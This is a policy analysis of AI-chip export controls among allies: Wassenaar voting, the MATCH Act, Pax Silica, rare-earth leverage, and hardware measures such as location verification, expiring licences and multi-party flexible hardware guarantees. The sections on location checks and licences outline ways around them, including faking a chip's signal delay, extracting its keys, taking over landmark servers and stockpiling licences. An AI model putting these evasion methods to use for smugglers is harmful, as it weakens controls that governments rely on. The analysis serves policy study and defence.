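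The best counterexample is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States, Russia and China all joined although none of them has a veto there. But they had largely decided they could do without the weapons it bans. Even so, when Congress passed the law to carry out the treaty in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A great power would probably demand at least a similar right of refusal before it let other countries vote on its chips.

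Majority voting can also hurt members that have done nothing wrong. Of Wassenaar's 42 members, 26 belong to the EU. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need only two more votes to adopt a control that the United States, Japan and South Korea all opposed. Countries without a chip industry could likewise vote to restrict the Netherlands' largest technology company. The veto protects these governments from each other as well as from Russia, which helps explain why friendly members are reluctant to give it up.

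A vote matters least when a single country makes the product. Suppose Wassenaar's members voted 41 to 1 to control extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, with the Netherlands opposed. Supply would not change, because each government licenses its own exports and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines. The Netherlands could also stop exports without any other member's vote, and to some extent it already has.

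The founders of a chip agreement could require two majorities, one of all members and one of the countries that make the item. Suppliers would then be more willing to join, and a hostile member that doesn't make the item could no longer block a decision. But hostile suppliers still could if there were enough of them. If three countries make the item and two must agree, the rule can tolerate one hostile supplier, but it can tolerate none if only one country makes the item.

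## Chip controls among allies, from the Dutch and Japanese rules to Pax Silica

Advanced chipmaking machines come from so few companies that a handful of governments can control their export without a voting body. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding, whose terms they never published, on exports of these machines to China. Each government then acted under its own law. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands followed in September with controls on ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. These are a generation older than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government has never let the company ship to China.

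The United States had restricted its own firms in October 2022. If Japan and the Netherlands hadn't followed, Chinese chipmakers could have bought many similar machines from Tokyo Electron, and American companies would have lost the business for nothing. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, recalls that the Dutch criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced their own that year, and have tightened them several times since.

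The understanding has no secretariat and no voting procedure, so a hostile member would have no veto. But a government could also drop its controls without breaking any published commitment.

### What takes the place of a treaty

Chip controls are more likely to survive one member's withdrawal when suppliers in different countries depend on one another than when they compete. If Japan stopped controlling etching machines, for example, Tokyo Electron could sell China what its American competitors cannot, so a single government can ruin that control by dropping out. Extreme ultraviolet machines are better protected because ASML builds them with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and with light-source parts from its own plant in San Diego. If a Dutch government wanted to sell these machines to China, Germany or the United States could stop production by withholding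 parts.

The United States also controls advanced chips made abroad, through the foreign direct product rule. Suppose TSMC makes an advanced AI chip in Taiwan for a customer in a third country. TSMC's plants use American software and equipment, so American law treats a sufficiently powerful chip much like an American product. Sending it to a restricted destination requires a licence from Washington, even if the chip never enters the United States. The rule's advanced-chip version applies to shipments anywhere in the world (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

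In December 2024 the United States also extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. Like the licence exception for equivalent controls on quantum computers, the exemption rewards governments that run their own controls. It is also a threat, because Washington can withdraw it.

The threat works on companies as well as governments. ASML needs American parts, customers and staff, so it would probably obey an American ban even if its own government objected.

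### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can still rent them in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security is trying to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator has to apply for a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

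The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million across a single data centre or several linked ones. A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule covers projects far below the frontier. Counting linked sites together makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting work between them.

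The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. The exemption seems reasonable, although a customer can use the same chips to train other models. The rule makes exporters, chip manufacturers and data centres investigate who owns their customers. Ownership is usually easier to establish than what a customer does with a rented chip.

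### A short list instead of three tiers

The November rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with headquarters in the United States don't need one if the exporter reports them, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This may be safer, because American courts can reach the owner, but it also gives American firms a commercial advantage. Some CoCom members suspected Washington of seeking a similar advantage through its export controls.

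The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November. Singapore is on the list, yet on the same day it signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains as one of ten "aligned partners". The two decisions are consistent, since a friendly government can have smugglers in its ports, but they show that joining an American coalition doesn't guarantee easier access to American chips.

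The Commerce Department also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences, blacklist the firms and people involved, or lower the country's status in the US export control system. Unlike Wassenaar's members, the United States can demote a partner without anyone else's agreement, and it also decides what counts as tolerating evasion.

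The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantities, and countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, would have got almost none. The middle tier included Israel, India and Singapore, as well as EU members such as Poland and Portugal. Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

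The tiers offended many partners, but each partner knew which tier it was in. The current list restricts fewer countries but is less predictable, because the Secretary of Commerce can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

### 150 days to match American rules

Congress is considering a harsher approach for chipmaking machines. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on China with American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The bill covers servicing as well as sales, which could include spare parts and maintenance for machines that ASML has already delivered, the Chinese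 news site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports.

American supporters of the bill argue that, after negotiations with allies since 2022, gaps remain between national rules, so allied firms can sell China machines that American firms may not. A deadline would at least force a decision, and the bill has sponsors in both parties.

The Dutch government objects to both the method and the scope of the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that it went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would not "have its policies dictated to it". China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML argues that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own machines. The company has a commercial interest in making this argument, but RUSI reached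 a similar conclusion about the quantum controls.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden took the Dutch side at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own commercial reasons, since Zeiss and Trumpf would lose business along with ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," and added that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage.

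That answers only part of the American complaint. Even if no controlled machine reaches China illegally, Dutch law still allows ASML sales and servicing there that the bill's supporters want to stop. The two sides disagree mainly about what the controls should cover, and better enforcement wouldn't settle that.

Sjoerdsma has said that if Congress passes the MATCH Act, he will ask the administration not to enforce it. An administration can leave a rule unenforced, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. But that rule was the Commerce Department's own regulation, while the MATCH Act would be a law requiring the department to act.

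On 8 December 2026 it was still unclear whether the MATCH Act would pass. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until next year if Congress couldn't amend it in time. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington for two days of talks. A delay might not preserve much of ASML's business in the long run, because Gallego expects enough political support to continue restrictions on China. Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also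 lose sales.

### Two dozen signatories and no exit clause

The State Department has meanwhile sought voluntary cooperation from partners. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Governments have since signed three texts connected with it.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | Seven at first, about two dozen by June 2026 | Shared aims for AI supply chains |
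| AI Opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | Policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Ten | Which technologies and infrastructure to protect, and five proposed working groups |

The first signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the launch without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, along with Germany, Kazakhstan, the European Union and six others. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) counts 24 signatories after that round, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

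The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. They "seek", "intend" and "endeavor" to do various things, but promise nothing specific enough for another government to hold them to. On protecting sensitive technology, they only "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", so each government keeps its own export controls. The text also contains no rule for making decisions, no procedure for leaving or for suspending a member, and no definition of a breach.

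These omissions do less harm than the lack of an expulsion clause at Wassenaar, because a hostile signatory would have no veto and the United States could stop inviting it to meetings. The signatory would still keep its signature as a credential, and whatever it had learned before anyone noticed it had turned hostile.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more specific. Its signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on a common framework for identifying what needs protection, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The framework covers technologies whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The five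 proposed working groups would deal with innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

These ten signatories do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based. Open Magazine reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, but accounts from late November and early December still listed ten signatories. Without the Netherlands and Taiwan, the working group on security could discuss chips but would lack the governments that license the most important machines and much of the manufacturing.

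It is also unclear who will pay for the plans. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, although the public notice listed total funding of zero. Such a system could help customs officers find smuggled chips, so it may be more useful for export controls than the declarations.

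Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far. He describes it as a hub-and-spoke design, in which the United States combines a common declaration with separate bilateral agreements. This lets Washington ask each partner for what that partner does best, but it leaves the partners with few commitments to one another.

### One framework or the other

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then joined a rival Chinese framework on AI. It is the only country known to be in both. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter, reported by Reuters in August, to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It doesn't name China, but its message is that governments cannot belong to both frameworks.

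The draft was undated, and Reuters could not learn when Washington would send it or whether the text would change before then. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

Washington has good reason to worry that a government in both frameworks could pass on what it learned in one to the other. But the Pax Silica Declaration contains no exclusivity rule, so the United States would be adding one after governments had signed. If it insisted, some of them might leave, and Kazakhstan would be hard to lose because it has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips need. Others might remain members but stop cooperating. Since membership brings few binding duties, Washington could get more by asking Kazakhstan for specific commitments on minerals and chip resale.

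*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes a broader objection. It calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" that politicises and blockades the AI supply chain. It argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' own companies of a market. It also says that a few countries shouldn't define the rules for a technology that affects everyone.

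The commercial part of this argument is hard to dismiss, since ASML says much the same about its Chinese sales. The point about a few countries setting the rules would also appeal to governments that belong to neither framework. That point is less persuasive coming from China, which also restricts exports for political reasons.

### Minerals against chips

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and for parts of chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, in response to American tariffs. In October it also claimed control over some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This closely resembled America's foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would review exports for use in advanced chips case by case.

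The United States had just extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. In November 2025, the United States and China each suspended their new rules as part of a trade truce. The truce also covered tariffs and other disputes, so it isn't clear how much leverage rare earths alone gave China. But China got Washington to suspend an export control within about six weeks of introducing it, which no Wassenaar member could have done with a veto.

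China can also use minerals against a single ally, as it has already done against Japan, which SIPRI described. It could do the same to the Netherlands if the Dutch government accepted the MATCH Act, and ASML would then face pressure from both China and the United States. An American promise to share minerals would be at least as useful to a government in that position as another declaration on chips.

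China's rare-earth chokepoint is probably easier to get around than ASML's. Other countries have rare earths and know how to refine them, though new mines and refineries take years to build. Pax Silica is partly an attempt to speed this up. Until it succeeds, any country that imposes new chip controls on China has to allow for the risk that China will restrict mineral exports in response.

The truce also gave allies a reason to question export controls. Allies accept losses from these controls because governments justify them as security measures. If Washington suspends a control in return for a trade concession, allies may reasonably ask why their own companies should go on losing sales. In December 2025, President Trump also announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The first seven governments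 signed the Pax Silica Declaration the same week.

### If a partner with a chokepoint turns

If a future Dutch government decided to sell ASML's best machines to China, the other governments could still update their own rules without Dutch consent and immediately stop sharing intelligence with The Hague. Removing the Netherlands from the proposed Pax Silica working groups, if it had joined them, would be more awkward because governments have published no procedure for excluding a member. Nothing suggests that the present Dutch government would allow such sales. Although it objects to American dictation, it has controls of its own.

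The other governments could also stop ASML from building machines. Germany could withhold mirrors and lasers, and the United States could withhold light-source parts. But TSMC, Samsung and Intel rely on ASML's machines and engineers, so a long stoppage would eventually reduce everyone's supply of chips. The threat is therefore credible as a way to prevent a particular sale, but much less credible as a permanent embargo.

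A change of course by South Korea would be harder to deal with, because Micron could not quickly replace the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make. The United States could apply the foreign direct product rule to Korean memory bound for China, but it would be threatening the companies that supply Nvidia.

Whether the other partners stayed together would depend partly on who seemed to have started the quarrel. Five EU governments sided with the Netherlands over the MATCH Act. They would have far less sympathy for a government that broke a signed agreement by selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China. If Washington had imposed the controls, it might find fewer allies willing to help enforce them. The MATCH Act could therefore close a gap in today's controls but make a real defection harder to punish.

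### If the United States becomes unreliable

Chip controls among allies depend far more on the United States than on any other partner. In terms of the threshold arithmetic, one vote is enough to decide, and the United States always holds it. No partner, however hostile, can block an American decision, but the arrangement has no protection if the United States itself becomes an adversary.

American policy has already been hard to follow. The Biden administration issued a worldwide system of tiers, and its successor abandoned it four months later. Washington suspended one control for a trade truce and then tightened others. In 2025 the Commerce Department, which partners are used to dealing with, limited its staff's foreign contacts. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, according to the rule's announcement. Allied officials may therefore not know whom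 to contact if they want to influence the next rule.

If the United States stopped enforcing its controls, the other governments could still update their own. The EU put advanced computing chips on its common list in 2025 and added more in 2026. But chips would be harder for them to control than chipmaking machines, because Nvidia is an American company and the foreign direct product rule is American law. Only Taiwan could easily stop TSMC's factories from shipping chips to China, and it relies on American military support, so it would hesitate to block sales that Washington had approved. The Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking machines would stay in force.

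The partners could also lose American intelligence on smugglers and front companies, since Pax Silica gives them no right to it. They have little practice sharing such information with one another directly, because the arrangement is centered on the United States.

The allies would be even worse off if Washington used its leverage against them. Washington could cut off a country that tolerates smuggling, and it could use the same power to win a tariff dispute. Allies could respond by withholding machines or memory, but the chips they would lose come largely from the same supply chain. Retaliation would therefore damage both sides. That prospect may deter Washington, but the allies would probably run short of computing power first.

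The EU comes closest to a fallback. Its common control list binds 27 countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, and together with Japan and South Korea they supply most of the lithography machines and advanced memory. This group could agree to notify one another when they refuse an export licence and to keep their controls aligned, whatever Washington did. So far their only forum for this is Wassenaar, which includes Russia. Any government that proposed a new forum would have to explain to Washington why it thought a fallback was necessary.

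## What a departing member keeps, and whether hardware can limit it

After a member turns hostile, governments can change the control list and suppliers can stop new deliveries, but the chips already delivered stay in that member's data centres. A cut-off protects the other members' lead fairly well, but it is much worse at keeping the hostile member below a fixed danger threshold, such as the computing power needed to train a model that can help design weapons.

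### A smaller share that can do more

Suppose a member's computing power equals 10 per cent of the other members' combined stock when supply stops. Seven per cent of its chips fail each year and it can't replace them, while the others' stock grows 2.5 times a year. After *t* years, its stock relative to theirs is:

10% × (0.93 ÷ 2.5)ᵗ

Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that one chip can do what took three a year before. Compared with the day of the cut-off, the member's remaining chips can then do this many times as much:

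(0.93 × 3)ᵗ

| Years after the cut-off | Stock relative to the others' | What the remaining chips can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 3.7% | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | 1.4% | 7.8 times as much |
| 3 | 0.5% | 22 times as much |

Better algorithms help both sides, so they cancel out of the first formula but not the second. The member falls far behind but still becomes more capable every year. Its capability would shrink only if more than two-thirds of its chips failed each year.

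The growth rate is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts current growth at about 2.2 times a year. At these rates, the member's relative stock after two years would be 1.0 per cent and 1.8 per cent respectively.

The failure rate of 7 per cent is an assumption, and probably too high. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced only about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate the relative stock after two years would be 1.6 per cent instead of 1.4, so failures hardly matter, and the member falls behind because the others keep buying chips.

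The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is also an assumption. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that decline comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't help a state with old chips, and training efficiency may improve more slowly than the cost of running models. A member cut off from foreign research might also learn of new methods late. With a one-year delay, its chips could do 2.6 times as much after two years, instead of 7.8 times.

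The member keeps a lot of compute in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. If the member and the others together held 15 million, the member would have about 1.4 million. Training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The member's chips could repeat that in about eleven days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Training a model that needed ten times as much would take three and a half months if it began on the day of the cut-off, and about two weeks if it began two years later.

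A cut-off also protects a lead less well if the industry slows down. Europe 2031 projects that shortages of chipmaking equipment, mainly extreme ultraviolet machines, will reduce growth to 1.25 times a year by 2031. At that rate, the member would still have 5.5 per cent of the others' stock after two years.

### Smuggled and home-made chips

Smugglers moved tens of thousands of controlled chips a year, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). If the member in the example smuggled in 50,000 H100s a year, it would add less than 4 per cent to its stock, which wouldn't replace the assumed failures. The same 50,000 chips would matter much more to a state that had none, which could use them to repeat the Grok 4 training run in under ten months.

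Domestic production could matter more, but the member would have to make chips worth 1.57 times its entire original stock in the first year to preserve its relative position, and more each year after that. If it made a fifth of its original stock each year, its relative size would still fall to 2 per cent in two years, though its chips could do about eleven times as much as at the start.

A member without advanced factories could also design its own chips and have a foreign foundry make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule limits this option by giving designers in restricted destinations fewer ways to qualify for such chips.

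### Withholding parts and servicing

Chipmaking machines depend on their suppliers far more than finished chips do. An extreme ultraviolet machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. Parts like this mirror need regular cleaning or replacement, often by the supplier's engineers. If the supplier stops sending parts and staff, a factory can use up its stock of spares, strip other machines or try to copy what it needs, but its output will probably fall.

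This limit needs no new technology. The MATCH Act would extend American legal controls on servicing to allied suppliers, but a willing government can already stop its own companies from providing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they were to use, and classed restrictions on chipmaking equipment as deployable now.

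| Limit | Maturity in 2026 | Effect on chips the member already has |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld parts and servicing | Usable now | None, but it slows production of new ones |
| Location verification | In use on over 100,000 Nvidia chips | None if they stay in the country |
| Expiring licences | Designs, with some building blocks in existing chips | Stops or slows them, if the lock holds |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Designs that need years of development | Enforces agreed rules on them, if the lock holds |

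Refusing to service chipmaking equipment works only against a member that makes chips, and most states don't. It also works slowly, and using it against a major producer such as Taiwan would reduce everyone's supply of chips, as a stoppage at ASML would.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and nothing travels faster than light, so a chip in Hong Kong needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. If the answer arrives within 3 milliseconds, the chip is not in Hong Kong.

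A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. Speeding up the reply is harder, but if the check allows for ordinary internet delays, a fast private cable can make a distant chip seem closer than it is. A smuggler could also take over a landmark server, or extract the chip's key and have a computer in Singapore reply in its place. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a register of every chip's approved location and more landmarks near countries with a high risk of smuggling. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size.

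The method can't detect theft from a ship or a warehouse, because chips can't respond until someone installs and connects them. Inspections can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors alleged that the men showed inspectors fake servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A signed reply from a working chip would have been harder to fake.

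Nvidia's position on location checks has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling controlled Nvidia chips at a market in Shenzhen. By December 2025 the company had built an optional location check that customers could install, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

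The industry had meanwhile opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion and which Congress may attach to the annual defence bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its November announcement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain.

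The version of the bill that passed in committee leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could settle for "periodic" audits, and gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that regular audits give a dishonest owner time to hide things. China opposes all three bills and has called the American curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

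Location verification does little about the chips a departing member keeps, because they are already where the exporter agreed to send them. The member can also disconnect them from the landmark servers that check their location. The checks are more useful before a break, when thousands of chips suddenly failing to respond could be a warning. After a break, they can help the remaining members identify which of their own companies are losing chips to smugglers.

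### Licences that run out

A chip could instead need regular permission to work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design that uses a small signed file as a licence:

1. A regulator signs a licence that names one chip, allows it a certain amount of work and carries a number.
2. The chip checks the signature and makes sure that the number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
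3. It counts its work and stops when the allowance runs out, unless it has another licence.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can deliver the licence file by hand. This makes licences much better suited than location checks to controlling a departing member's chips. The other members only have to stop issuing licences, and the departing member can't keep its chips running by disconnecting them from the internet.

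How much licensing limits a departing member, though, depends heavily on the design. The 2024 design would ideally let a chip store several licences so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt its work. A member planning to leave could collect licences first, so regulators would have to keep the total allowance small. Some designs slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes one, from the research organisation RAND, in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The member in the example would still have the equivalent of about 14,000 H100s, roughly eighteen times the rented computing power at which the November rule begins to require a licence.

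The harder problem is that the member has the chips. It can break hundreds of them in a laboratory to learn how to unlock the rest. A licence check in the chip's ordinary control software may have a single weak point. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker has to defeat all or most of them. Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, according to Ansari, and 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's transistors.

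Ansari thinks hardware of this kind should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than make it impossible. That is a sensible standard while a member still admits inspectors. After it has expelled them, as North Korea did, nobody can check the seals, and only hardware that actually prevents tampering would help.

### Fear of a foreign kill switch

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them.

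Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers, but the security argument is serious. Someone who stole the key that signs licences could license every smuggled chip, and someone who found a way to cancel licences could shut down hospitals and banks along with their target data centres. Security features in ordinary processors have failed repeatedly, and Ansari lists several attacks on Intel's protected computing areas. Location checks carry much less of this risk because they only report where a chip is.

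The political objection may be harder to overcome. Ansari rates remote disabling as a research problem technically but as speculative politically, because many states would refuse to give another government that power. American allies, like China, have reason to worry about this. If Washington could switch off data centres in Europe, it would have far more leverage in a trade dispute than it gets from withholding new chips.

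Buyers could respond to built-in controls by going elsewhere. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve trust in American technology. Huawei already sells AI chips without American licences. If a buyer switches, the American supplier loses the sale and the other members lose any control over the hardware. This objection is weaker if all the major producers add controls together rather than one country acting alone, but that would require an agreement that includes China.

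### A processor that several states control

Such an agreement might use flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes them as a substitute for an inspector whom every great power would trust. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that all its data and instructions pass through. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

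The guarantee processor could prove limited facts about a chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, such as by blocking larger runs. Changing the rules would take an update signed by several governments, so a member that left the agreement could not change them on its own chips. A chip that didn't get a valid update every three months or so would stop working.

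Governments would have to trust the device first. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be fully open. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest thoroughly testing one device in a thousand, which would give a 63 per cent chance of detecting a sabotaged batch of 1,000. They also consider giving each device two guarantee processors, made by rival blocs, whose outputs must match. That would stop either bloc from secretly loosening the rules, but either could shut the device down by making its own processor's output differ.

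These hardware controls are not ready. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building new chips, adding parts to existing hardware, or changing that hardware's software. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. He found no prototype that requires several parties to approve a training run. A member that turned hostile before about 2030 would therefore keep mostly chips that lack these controls.

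A state that makes its own chips could also leave by producing ordinary ones again. Aarne and Petrie accept this, but point out that it would take time and give the others a chance to react. They suggest that governments could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone.

### Who can switch off whose chips

The threshold arithmetic for votes also applies to keys, but a deadlock has a different effect. If members of an ordinary body fail to agree, the old rules stay in force, whereas chips stop working if key holders fail to renew an expiring licence.

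If *h* of *n* key holders turn hostile and a renewal needs *k* signatures, they must be unable either to license their own chips or to stop everyone else's. The two voting limits therefore apply together:

*h* < *k* ≤ *n* − *h*

| Key holders | Signatures needed to withstand one hostile holder | Signatures needed to withstand two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 | 2 | Impossible |
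| 5 | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 to 6 | 3, 4 or 5 |

An agreement between only the United States and China therefore has no safe signature threshold. If one signature is enough, a hostile government can keep its own chips running, and if both are required, either government can shut down the other's chips. The two might accept the second arrangement as mutual deterrence, but it would fail if one of them had secretly learned to unlock its own chips. An independent third key holder would solve the problem in principle, though it would be hard to find one that both governments trusted.

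Changing the rules is a separate decision and can have a different threshold. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, all the key holders must sign a change, while a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules when they expire. With five holders, one hostile holder could block every change, but any three of the others could keep the chips running under the old rules. This would resemble Wassenaar since 2022, where the old list still works but a single member can block new items. Three holders acting together could refuse the extension and stop everyone's chips.

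Extensions can also help a government cheat. If one signature were enough, it could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for a hidden data centre. Chips can prove which version they are running, but only if their owner presents them, and a government can claim that some were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing licences to missing chips. That requires a separate licence for every device, which would also let the key holders switch off a single country's chips. Members would want this power over a hostile member, but every government would fear that the others might use it against them.

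The founders would also have to decide how to remove a key holder. The factory would build the holders' public keys into each device, so the other holders could presumably remove a key only through an update. If updates need every signature, a hostile holder would have to approve its own removal, as Russia would at Wassenaar. A lower threshold for replacing keys would avoid this, but only if the founders included it before the chips left the factory. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over rule changes, because the others could otherwise agree to slow chips that one of them relies on. For the same reason, those states would probably resist a clause that let others remove their keys.

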